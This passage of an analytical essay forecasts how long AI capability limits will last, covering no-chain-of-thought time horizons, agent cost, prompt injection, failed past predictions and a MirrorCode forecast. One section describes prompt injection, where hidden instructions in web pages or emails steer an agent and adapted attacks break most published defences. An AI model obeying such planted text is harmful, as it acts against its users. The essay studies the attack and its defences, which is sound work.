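Real models fall well short of these bounds, because one useful step of reasoning may take several layers. Tools extend what a model can solve much further. A model that has to solve a sudoku in one pass must settle every conflict at once. With written steps, it can try a number, notice a contradiction and go back. With a code interpreter, it can write a short program that tries the possibilities in well under a second.

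*Think Fast* (2026) measured how much models can do without written reasoning steps (chain of thought). It asked models for immediate answers and expressed the results as 50% time horizons. GPT-5.5's horizon was 3 minutes, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

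*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a run of GPT-6 Astra on the same questions on 7 September 2026. It puts the model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. If that is right, Astra passed the level forecast for 2028 more than a year early and may already have reached the level forecast for 2030.

The estimate depends heavily on assumptions, because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks and the set contains few long tasks. The researchers therefore invented ten harder benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them.

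| Tasks used | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| The 31 real benchmarks with short answers | 2.5 hours |
| The same, plus ten imaginary ones (2 to 96 hours) | 19 minutes |
| The same, plus three imaginary ones (4, 8 and 16 hours) | 43 minutes |
| Real benchmarks, without those Astra had saturated | 9 minutes |

The third figure is a median of resampled estimates and the others are direct fits, but the spread is much too large for that difference to explain. A commenter objected that the researchers had assigned the zero scores rather than measured them. The researchers replied that the curve fitted without these tasks is not informative either, and that it would be surprising if a model could do 32 hours of human work in its head. That seems fair, but it means nobody has measured the upper end of the range.

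Astra's horizon may also be shorter than half an hour. On the 16 benchmarks that could still measure it, its horizons ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, with a median of 2 to 3 minutes, close to GPT-5.5's overall figure. This comparison understates Astra's ability because it leaves out everything the model had mastered. But even with the ten imaginary benchmarks included, its horizon at 80% success was only about a minute and a half. The 7-minute forecast has probably been exceeded, but longer tests are needed to confirm that Astra can do half an hour's thinking without writing it out. The UK AI Security Institute also estimated 30 minutes, using only mathematics.

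Even meaningless text can help. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contain no work on the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel. On one test of strategic reasoning, however, counting to ten lowered the score by 14 points.

The bound on what a model can do in one pass is real, but its position is unknown and has moved quickly. More importantly, a coding agent writes out its reasoning and runs programs, so the bound limits it only when it answers without doing either. The bound matters more to people who monitor models by reading their written reasoning, because a model that can plan for longer without writing leaves them less to read.

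### Cost

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which spending on an agent and spending the same amount on a human achieve the same improvement. Agents do better than humans on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR's method had three steps:

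1. It estimated what people achieve. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.
2. It ran agents on the contest's record from March 2026, in six runs that cost around $10,000 each, and repeated the measurements to remove gains that came from chance.
3. It found the budget at which each agent's curve crossed the human line.

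The horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000, though The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts the highest at $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no speedup that held up when measured again. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. At METR's estimated rate, people would have made it about 4% faster for $10,000.

Although the result is in dollars, it mostly describes a limit of ability. METR (2026) discusses another measure that separates limits of ability from limits of cost, the lowest cost at which a model reaches a fixed score. If the model can reach the score but only at an unattractive price, cheaper computing will eventually remove the obstacle. The cost is infinite if the model can't reach the score at all, and cheaper computing doesn't help. On the speedrun, the better agents found some improvements early and then stopped finding them. METR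 thinks a more efficient harness would lower the cost but probably not raise the maximum speedup.

METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples cheaply, but sending it back brings in few more. A person can reach higher, so continued spending on people still produces gains. If agents one day keep finding improvements for as long as people do, the two curves will never cross and there will be no expenditure horizon, which would be a clear sign that the limit has gone for this kind of work.

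The July figures are already old. The Decoder points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and newer models have come out since. The tests also had agents work alone, while most researchers use them as assistants.

For ordinary tasks, the evidence on cost is mixed. Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, warns that if the cost of running agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can do, the best agents will become less competitive with people even as their time horizons rise. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that this has not happened. It estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not grown as the models improved.

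The 3% leaves out the cost of checking the agent's work. Suppose a person would take ten hours to do a job at $150 an hour, or $1,500 in total. An agent's attempt would cost 3% of that, or $45, and at 50% success it would take two attempts on average, or $90. If somebody needs an hour to check each attempt, checking adds $300. The total of $390 is still much cheaper than hiring a person to do the job, but more than three quarters of it is human time, which won't get cheaper when computing does. Experiments can also keep costs up when language models get cheaper. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so even free language models would have saved less than a third.

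In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a month. That is twice the pay for an eight-hour day at METR's rate of $150 an hour. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models and has unusual reasons to spend, but a high price alone is probably a poor reason to expect researchers to give up agents. A limit based on cost lasts longest when most of the money goes to something other than the model, such as laboratory work, large training runs or expert review.

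### Missing information

Some failures have nothing to do with intelligence. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete inactive customers from a database and does not mention whether to keep their invoices. Of the companies that would give exactly this instruction, 70% want to keep them and 30% do not. An agent that sees only the instruction can be right at most 70% of the time. In general, if x is everything the agent can observe and y is the correct action, then:

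highest possible success rate = Σₓ P(x) · maxᵧ P(y | x)

Under the formula, an agent does best by choosing the action most likely to be right in each situation it can observe. A more capable model may estimate the probabilities better, but it cannot exceed the success rate of always choosing that action. The SWE-bench Pro task whose hidden test contradicted its instructions about spaces is an extreme case.

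Most benchmarks use self-contained tasks, as the newsletter Understanding AI notes, so they don't show this limit. At work, an employee learns from colleagues why an old function must stay, or which customer complained last time. An agent can't look this up if nobody wrote it down.

This argument is the most certain of the five as long as the information stays out of reach, but often it doesn't have to. The agent can ask a question, search old messages or run an experiment, and the company can give it access to more records. How long the limit lasts then depends on the organisation. A bank with strict rules on customer data may keep the information from an agent for years, while a small startup could give it access to everything in an afternoon.

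People also blame missing information too readily for agents' failures. When coding agents in Foresight-SWE missed defects that the task did not mention, the facts they needed were often in the code or in public documentation. If a competent newcomer with the same files and nobody to ask could work out the right answer, the information was available and a better model may find it.

### Opponents who adapt

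In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in web pages, emails or code that an agent may read. The model receives its user's instructions and this outside material as one stream of text, and no known training method makes it separate the two perfectly.

Testing a defence only against known attacks makes it look stronger than it is, because real attackers look for whatever still works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, examined 12 published defences, most of which had stopped almost every attack in their original tests. Attacks adapted to each defence broke through most of them more than 90% of the time.

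Even a small remaining weakness matters if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If a new model reduces the success rate per attempt to 0.1%, the same attacker still has about a 26% chance.

The best objection is that defenders can adapt too, and they need not rely on the model to notice an attack. An agent without permission to send data outside the company cannot leak it, even if a web page contains instructions to do so. Such restrictions can work very well, but they make the agent less useful. It therefore seems safe to expect that, for the next year, agents with broad permissions and access to untrusted text will not be reliably secure. The broader claim that agents cannot be used safely with untrusted text has much less support.

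### What happened to earlier "cannot" claims

Past claims can test these grounds, because their authors stated a mechanism before anyone knew the result.

In March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models which write one token after another are "doomed". If each token has a probability e of leading outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and practically zero for 10,000, so long reasoning would almost always fail. The formula is correct if a model never recovers from a mistake, but models learned to notice and repair some of theirs. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its models trained to reason at length, and reported that accuracy rose when the model had more time to think.

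The claims about planning were based on better experiments. Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested models on problems such as Blocksworld, where the model must list the moves needed to rearrange stacks of blocks. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 produced a correct plan about 12% of the time on average across its domains. The group's 2024 paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* explained that language models fail because they spend a fixed amount of computation on each token, so they retrieve something that resembles a plan instead of searching for one that works.

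The same group then tested o1-preview in September 2024. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% when the researchers disguised the names of objects and actions, and about 24% of a set that required longer plans. A conventional planning program solves all of them. The researchers reasonably regarded o1 as a different kind of system from the models they had criticised, but readers who took the title to be about AI in general had been misled. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as a well-known planner. Disguised names still lowered its results, but less than for earlier models.

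Half of the 2024 paper has held up. The paper recommended that a model propose plans and a separate, reliable program check them. A coding agent that runs tests and revises its work follows much the same design.

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, making the puzzles gradually harder. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to zero and the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Giving the models the solution method did not help. The paper concluded that the models faced a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

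Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointing out that n discs require 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the full list for 15 discs has 32,767 moves and may not fit in the permitted output. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, the models could write one. Lawsen also noted that the models had scored zero on some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles because those puzzles had no solution.

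A more careful follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), supported both sides. When given only solvable river crossings, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could proceed in small steps, so output length was only part of the reason.

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how they gave the method to a small model with no special training in reasoning, asked for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each move. LeCun's formula leaves out the effect of this voting. A single copy that is wrong 1% of the time has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If nine such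 copies vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 80 million moves, and the whole list comes out right about 99% of the time. The success came from the system around the model, so Apple's finding about models working alone with that prompt is still true.

The programming claim failed fastest. In June 2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro* reported that the best models solved none of its hard contest problems without external tools. The paper suggested that models were good at applying known techniques but poor at problems that require a new observation. In September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved all 12 problems of the world finals for university programming teams within the contest's time limit. The problems were different and one of the models was unreleased, so this result does not measure progress on *LiveCodeBench Pro*, but it is hard to reconcile with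 the idea that models lacked the required kind of insight.

Whether a claim has failed can also depend on how its author defines it. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), he replied that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, meaning larger models and more data. He credits much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and harnesses, and considers this a vindication. He may be right about the narrow claim, since the gains from training, scale and tools are hard to separate. But a manager deciding whether to buy a coding agent gets the tools along with the model, so for that decision the title was wrong about where progress would stop.

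| Claim | Stated mechanism | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers go wrong (LeCun, March 2023) | Errors accumulate with every token | Longer reasoning improved accuracy | 18 months |
| Language models can't plan (Kambhampati's group, 2023–24) | Fixed computation per token, so no search | Fell for standard problems; disguised names still cause losses | About 16 months from the first paper |
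| Reasoning collapses on hard puzzles (Apple, June 2025) | A barrier to general reasoning | Fell with programs and with voting; partly held for models working alone | Days; 5 months |
| Models can't solve the hardest contest problems (*LiveCodeBench Pro*, June 2025) | Lack of new observations | Models solved a comparable contest | 3 months |
| Pure scaling will hit a wall (Marcus, 2022) | Neural networks need symbolic methods | Disputed | – |
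| Nobody knows how to stop prompt injection (Willison, September 2022) | Instructions and data arrive as the same kind of text | Still holds for agents with broad permissions | More than 4 years so far |

The first three claims were based on bounded computation or something close to it, and all three stopped being true when the model could write, check or run programs. The limits held better where the original conditions stayed the same. The programmer Simon Willison's claim about prompt injection was based on the actions of attackers, an obstacle that new models have not removed. Few people made dated predictions based on slow checking or missing information, so those obstacles have hardly been tested.

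However, a list of famous claims is biased, because people retell stories of experts who were proved wrong within months, while correct predictions that agents would keep failing at something rarely make news. A fairer method is to choose a set of tasks first and count the outcomes for all of them.

In the tests of reasoning without written steps, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored below 50% on 14 of the 37 benchmarks. By September, Astra scored above 50% on nine of those and below 50% on the other five: sudoku, two other kinds of logic puzzle, crosswords and a hashing task. The sudoku score rose only from 25% to 31%, while the ARC-AGI-1 score rose from 28% to 92%. Astra also did worse than GPT-5.5 on four of the 37 benchmarks.

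About two thirds of these limits fell in under five months, though some of the change may be due to the different prompt the researchers used for Astra. The tasks also exclude the written steps and tools that a coding agent would use, and an agent that can write a sudoku solver would get past the five limits that remained.

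## Forecasting whether a boundary will hold for six to twelve months

A forecast about a task boundary needs a success rate, a deadline and a probability, as in "There is a 30% chance that no agent will complete half of these 20 rewrites by 30 June." A forecast such as "Agents will still struggle with large rewrites next year" has none of these, so nobody can later say whether it was right.

Forecasters have four main ways to estimate the probability. They can measure how long earlier boundaries lasted, extend a trend, predict the score from a general index of model ability, or ask people for their judgement.

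### Counting how long past boundaries lasted

The first method needs no theory of how agents work. The forecaster lists past boundaries, records how long each one lasted, and assumes that the new one will behave like the others. Suppose someone has followed ten boundaries (these numbers are invented):

| Outcome | Months observed |
|---|---|
| Fell | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14, 19 |
| Still standing | 12, 24 |

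The last two are incomplete observations. Their full lifetimes are unknown, but they are longer than 12 and 24 months. If the risk of falling is the same every month, the estimate is:

monthly risk = boundaries that fell / total months observed = 8 / 104 = 0.077

half-life = ln 2 / 0.077 = 9 months

share surviving t months = 0.5^(t/9)

With a 9-month half-life, 63% of boundaries still hold after six months and 40% after twelve. Leaving out the two that still hold today would shorten the estimated half-life to 5.9 months and lower the twelve-month figure to 24%. Lists of famous failed predictions tend to mistakenly omit such cases.

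A forecaster can also avoid assuming that risk is constant. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patient survival, starts at 100% and goes through the falls in date order. At each one, it multiplies the survival rate by the share of boundaries still under observation that did not fall. For the ten invented cases, it gives 60% at six months and 40% at twelve, close to the formula's results.

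Ten cases are too few for either method to be precise. The 95% interval for the half-life runs from about 5 to 21 months, so the true twelve-month survival rate could be from 16% to 67%.

Nobody knows a universal rate at which real boundaries fall, and there may not be one. GPT-5.5 scored below 50% on 14 benchmarks without written reasoning. About four and a half months later, GPT-6 Astra passed 50% on nine of them, which implies a half-life of about three months for these boundaries. Prompt injection, however, has remained unsolved for more than four years. A list of boundaries will therefore have a shorter half-life if it contains more puzzles and fewer security problems.

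The nine boundaries that fell also did so with a single new model, so they are closer to one observation than to nine. Boundaries tend to fall in groups when a company releases a much better model. The usual interval treats them as independent, so it is too narrow.

It is also hard to measure how long a capability boundary lasted. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes Anthropic's tests with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks at all. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one of them on its own in under ten minutes. The boundary stopped holding sometime in those nine months, but two tests are not enough to determine when, or how long it had existed before the first test.

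A boundary's age can help predict whether it will hold if some boundaries are much more durable than others. Suppose half of all boundaries have a half-life of three months and the other half have one of three years. A new boundary then has a 57% chance of surviving six months. One that has already stood for a year is probably the durable kind, so its chance of surviving another six months is 84%. Age is still weaker evidence than a stated reason for durability.

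### Extending a trend

The second method fits a line to past progress and extends it. For time horizons, this means assuming the doubling time stays the same. Forecasters usually test such a method with a backtest, fitting the line to older data only and comparing its predictions with what happened next.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) fitted a trend to METR's time horizons for frontier models released in 2023 and 2024, then used it to predict the 50% horizons of the eight later models. All eight did better than predicted, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times as long as the trend implied. At the more recent doubling time of 129 days, a factor of 3.6 is about eight months of progress, so someone using the old trend to judge whether a boundary would last another six months could easily have been wrong.

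The eight misses in the same direction aren't independent evidence, because every model is compared with the same trend line. If its slope is too low, every later model will probably be above it. The backtest therefore shows that progress sped up once, after 2024, but not that trends are always too slow. Malo and colleagues warn that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result.

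Nobody could have made this forecast at the end of 2024 either, because it uses horizons from METR's January 2026 task set, which made the trend steeper. A backtest on the tasks available in late 2024 might have given a smaller error.

A second, weaker check uses the same paper's projection that models will reach 50% success on 40-hour tasks around December 2026 if the trend since 2023 continues. If press reports on METR's November update are right, GPT-6 Astra had already reached that level in September, so the extrapolation again seems to have been slightly slow.

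A sudden jump poses a different problem, which is whether to treat it as a single step or as a new rate of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Claude Mythos Preview, whose gain over earlier models was worth more than eight months of progress at the previous rate. One suggested cause is a larger or better first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. If Anthropic made a one-off move to a bigger class of model, the right forecast adds one step and then continues at the old rate. A forecast that treats the jump as the new rate will soon run far ahead of actual progress. However, according to the article, the amount of computation Anthropic may have used was roughly what the long-term trend would predict.

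For a deadline six to twelve months away, the choice of trend can decide whether a boundary is forecast to hold. Malo and colleagues also fitted a line to all models since 2019, which moves the 40-hour date from December 2026 to November 2027. In the autumn of 2026, the first line implied that the boundary would fall within months, and the second that it would last about a year. Their range for each date covers only the variation between models, not the uncertainty in METR's tasks. Running both trends and treating the gap between them as part of the uncertainty is safer than choosing one.

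Multiplying every new projection by 3.6 to correct for the backtest would be a mistake, because the recent trend already includes the faster progress. The correction would be right only if progress accelerated again by the same amount.

### Predicting scores from a capability index

A trend in one benchmark uses only that benchmark's results. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many, with a method that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, all estimated together from the known scores:

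expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The method can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks, just as chess ratings can compare two players who have never met.

To forecast a score, a forecaster estimates the benchmark's difficulty (D) and slope (α) from the models already tested, projects the best model's capability at the deadline, and puts these values into the formula. For example, on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.15, a model at 150 on the index should score 18%, one at 160 should score 50%, and one at 170 should score 82%.

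The method fails when every model scores zero, which is when a forecaster most wants to use it. Zero scores show only that the benchmark's difficulty is well above the best model's capability. The gap could be 20 points or 100, and the formula gives very different dates for the two. The forecast becomes much better once a few models have scored, say, 5%, 10% and 20%, but by then the boundary is visibly moving.

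The formula also assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything. The fair way to test this is out of sample. The tester hides a model's results on some benchmarks, estimates its capability from the others and predicts the hidden results. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports figures that show how such a prediction can go wrong for coding:

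| Model | Overall index | Software engineering only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Anyone who used the overall index to predict which of these models was better at coding would have chosen the wrong one. Astra leads by two points on the overall index but trails by three on the software engineering index. By Naam's rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points, that five-point difference equals a full doubling. Astra's high overall score owes much to mathematics, where it set a record of 170. The software engineering index is therefore the better starting point for forecasting a coding boundary, though it rests on fewer benchmarks.

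The index is even less reliable for work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. A higher index score probably means better work, but without a difficulty value for these tasks, we cannot use the formula to calculate how much higher a model would have to score to meet that standard.

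### What experts and crowds have predicted

People can consider things a formula leaves out, such as a new training method or an announced product. Their record of forecasting AI is mixed, and they err in different directions on different kinds of questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of specialists for numerical predictions. The median forecast for 2026 was 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, where the best models had scored zero in June 2025. A model reached 33% on one problem set. Its average over several sets might be lower, so the forecast could be off by less than 19 points, but it still seems to have been too low.

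The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. When the group later graded the scenario, it found that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a second grading raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a year of predicted progress takes over 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. Either delay is enough to make a forecast with a twelve-month deadline wrong, even if it correctly describes what will eventually happen.

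On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, the expected dates for general AI have moved later. This suggests that the earlier forecasts were too optimistic about the pace, but only if the dates moved by more than the time that passed between forecasts. If forecasters always think an event has a 50% chance of happening within five years, their median date will move one month later every month, even though nothing has surprised them.

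In these records, forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast scores would rise on tasks that a program can mark, as with the time horizons and LiveCodeBench Pro. Forecasts of broad change in the world, including the automation of whole jobs, have more often overestimated its speed. Naam's figures on slower progress in real work at OpenAI are consistent with this. The difference is probably because a better model or harness is enough to raise a benchmark score, while broad change also requires firms to reorganise their work, give agents access and check the results.

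The pattern shows which way to adjust a forecast but gives hardly any guidance on how far. It also comes from few records, and the *AI 2027* group expected faster progress than most people did from the start. For a boundary defined by automatic tests, it seems sensible to set the probability that it will fall somewhat higher than the trend implies. For a claim that agents will be able to take over a particular job, the adjustment should be downward.

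### Signs that a boundary is about to fall

Some boundaries show warning signs before they fall, the clearest being an occasional success. Finding one takes many attempts, because an agent that succeeds 2% of the time has an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, compared with 87% in 100.

OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code, show both the value and the limits of this sign. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives these scores:

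| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

With extra attempts, Sol solved another 12.8% of the tasks, which suggests that those were within reach. Astra then solved tasks that Sol had failed on all four attempts, and these made up at least 19 percentage points of Astra's one-attempt score. An occasional success is therefore good evidence that a boundary is weak, but failure on all four attempts doesn't reliably show that it will hold.

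A second sign is a failed run that gets almost everything right. Its strength depends on whether the remaining errors share a cause. Suppose an agent's program passes 90% of the 1,000 tests it must pass. If errors were independent, the failure rate per test would have to fall by a factor of more than 140 before the agent had an even chance of passing them all. But errors often share a cause. One missing feature can make 100 tests fail, and adding it would fix them all. Someone has to look at the failures to tell these cases apart. A run that passes 99.9% of the tests is a much stronger sign than one that passes 90%.

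The third sign is that a larger budget or a better harness raises the score. This happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, and Astra then did far better even with the standard harness. If a larger budget makes no difference, that is some evidence that the boundary will hold, but the test's own limits may be holding the score down. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that scores sometimes stop rising because of a time limit or a cap on the number of steps. Testers have to lift those limits before concluding that more computation doesn't help.

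Even a success that costs too much to be useful can be a sign that a boundary won't hold, because costs can fall quickly. Malo and colleagues report that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of the exercises in Aider, a coding benchmark, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. But newer models aren't always cheaper to run. On the same MirrorCode tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

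None of these signs has a measured false alarm rate. To measure one, researchers would have to record the signs for many boundaries in advance and count how often the boundary then fell. Until then, the signs can justify a moderate change in a forecast that rests mainly on other evidence.

### A worked example with MirrorCode

MirrorCode is a good case for combining the methods. In this benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an agent must recreate a whole program without seeing its source code. Hundreds or thousands of tests compare the new program's output with the original's, and on average about a third of these tests are hidden from the agent. The agent solves the task only if every output matches exactly.

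Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, when the benchmark came out in June 2026. GPT-5.5 had 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 32%. Epoch sorts the benchmark's 25 programs into small, medium and large. The Decoder reported that all the models could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none had solved a large one.

Other accounts of the same results seem to contradict this. Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 successfully reimplemented pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. "Reimplemented" may include programs that fail a few tests. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* also describes gotree, a set of tools for biologists, as reimplemented, and adds in a note that the best versions failed one of 2,001 tests. If pkl was a similar near miss, or if Epoch does not count it as large, both statements are true.

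A forecast question has to settle such points in advance:

> Will Epoch AI report by 26 December 2026 that an AI model, without human help, passed 100% of the tests for at least one program that MirrorCode classed as large in June 2026? Will it report this by 26 June 2027? Any implementation language and any budget count.

The answer should come from the results for individual programs, because the average over all programs can rise without a model solving any of the large ones. It also depends on what Epoch reports, so the answer would be no if a model could do the task but nobody had tested it.

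The next step is to estimate the two probabilities from information available in June. An estimate made later can't be completely free of hindsight, but each figure below was public by June or follows from a stated assumption.

Nobody has measured a base rate for how often boundaries like this one fall, so the invented 9-month half-life is a placeholder. With that half-life, the boundary would have a 37% chance of falling within six months and a 60% chance within twelve.

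Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. Extending that trend gives a horizon of about 67 hours at the first deadline and 175 hours at the second. Epoch thought the hardest programs would take a person weeks to months, so an easier large one might take a working month, or 167 hours. If it does, and the curve of success rate against task length keeps the slope it had for Opus 4.6, the predicted success rates are 37% at the first deadline and 51% at the second.

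These figures could be too high or too low. The same calculation gives 25% for June itself, when no model had solved a large program, so MirrorCode may be harder than METR's tasks of the same length because it requires an exact match. But the question requires only one success on any of the large programs, and an exact specification with plenty of visible tests should help an agent. There is no good way to measure either effect here, so the figures are left unadjusted.

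According to Epoch, the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on MirrorCode, compared with 56% for the leading models in June. In the index formula, that is a gain of 1.09 in log-odds. If capability keeps rising at the same rate, the overall score will be about 69% after six months and 79% after twelve. Much of that gain would have to come from medium and large programs, since the small ones leave little room for improvement.

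For large programs alone, the formula requires a starting value above zero. Suppose the best model in June had a 10% chance of success on each program, which is low enough to be consistent with no successes. The same rate of progress would raise this to 16% after six months and 25% after twelve. If there were four such programs with independent chances, the probability of at least one success would be 50% at six months and 68% at twelve. Both the 10% and the number of programs are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them.

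The early evidence suggests that the boundary will fall. Clark reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four of the other eight had a run above 99%. Failed runs typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Software can mark the work automatically, so slow checking is not a reason to expect the boundary to hold. The main reasons it might hold are that a single odd case can spoil a run and that serious attempts are expensive. A single run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and $2,600. A reasonable estimate is a 65% chance that the boundary falls within six months and an 85% chance within twelve, though figures 15 points higher or lower would also be defensible.

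| Method | By 26 December 2026 | By 26 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (placeholder) | 37% | 60% |
| Time-horizon trend | 37% | 51% |
| Index formula | 50% | 68% |
| Judgement and early signs | 65% | 85% |
| Average | 47% | 66% |
| Final forecast | 55% | 75% |

The final forecast is higher than the average because progress on automatically marked tasks had already outpaced earlier trends. For example, METR estimated faster doubling in January than it had in March 2025. The size of the increase, eight or nine points, is a judgement and wasn't calculated from a formula.

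All the methods forecast that the boundary was more likely than not to be crossed within a year, but they gave different answers on whether it would last six months. A manager who read in June that "no model can rebuild a large program" could have relied on that claim for the summer, but should not have based a 2027 plan on it.

### Checking and scoring the forecast

In September 2026, Epoch AI still described MirrorCode as "not fully solved". This doesn't show whether a model had rebuilt a large program, because the benchmark would remain unsolved even if a model had rebuilt one and failed the rest.

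The scores on Epoch AI's current leaderboard can't be compared directly with June's 56%. Epoch AI has dropped the small programs, which were the easiest, so a model's average would fall even if its ability had not changed. It tests the 15 medium and large programs in two programming languages each, three times per task. Each attempt may now use up to 10 billion tokens but must end within seven days, so a run as long as June's 19-day one would be stopped before it finished. If models still fail on the large programs under these rules, anyone interpreting the result should first check whether the runs were cut short.

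The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so a useful forecaster has to do better than that over many questions. The MirrorCode forecasts can have three results:

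| First large program solved | Six-month forecast (55%) | Twelve-month forecast (75%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 26 December 2026 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Between the two deadlines | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Later or never | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

If the boundary falls by either deadline, the two forecasts together score better than 50–50 guesses. If it lasts beyond June 2027, they score much worse, mostly because the twelve-month forecast gave a high probability that it would fall by then.

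The results on the 14 benchmarks without written reasoning are already enough to score a forecast. The 9-month half-life would have given each boundary a 29% chance of falling in the four and a half months before Astra's test. Nine fell and five held, so the Brier score is (9 × 0.71² + 5 × 0.29²) / 14, or about 0.35. That is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, which shows that a half-life estimated from other data can forecast badly when it does not fit the boundaries in question.

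A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 55% chance fail to happen 45% of the time. If the true chance is always 70%, it takes roughly 300 independent questions to show reliably that a forecaster who says 70% is better than one who says 55%. Boundaries also stop holding at the same time when a strong model appears, so 300 questions about the same few releases would be weaker evidence than 300 independent ones.

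An agent that rebuilds a large program would settle the forecast about MirrorCode's boundary without showing that it could design a new program from a customer's vague request. A reader commenting on Epoch's newsletter objected that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little overall design, and that the original program gives the agent an exact specification. The models may also have seen the original code in training. Epoch doubts that memorization explains most of the results, because the models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did, but it can't rule out some effect.
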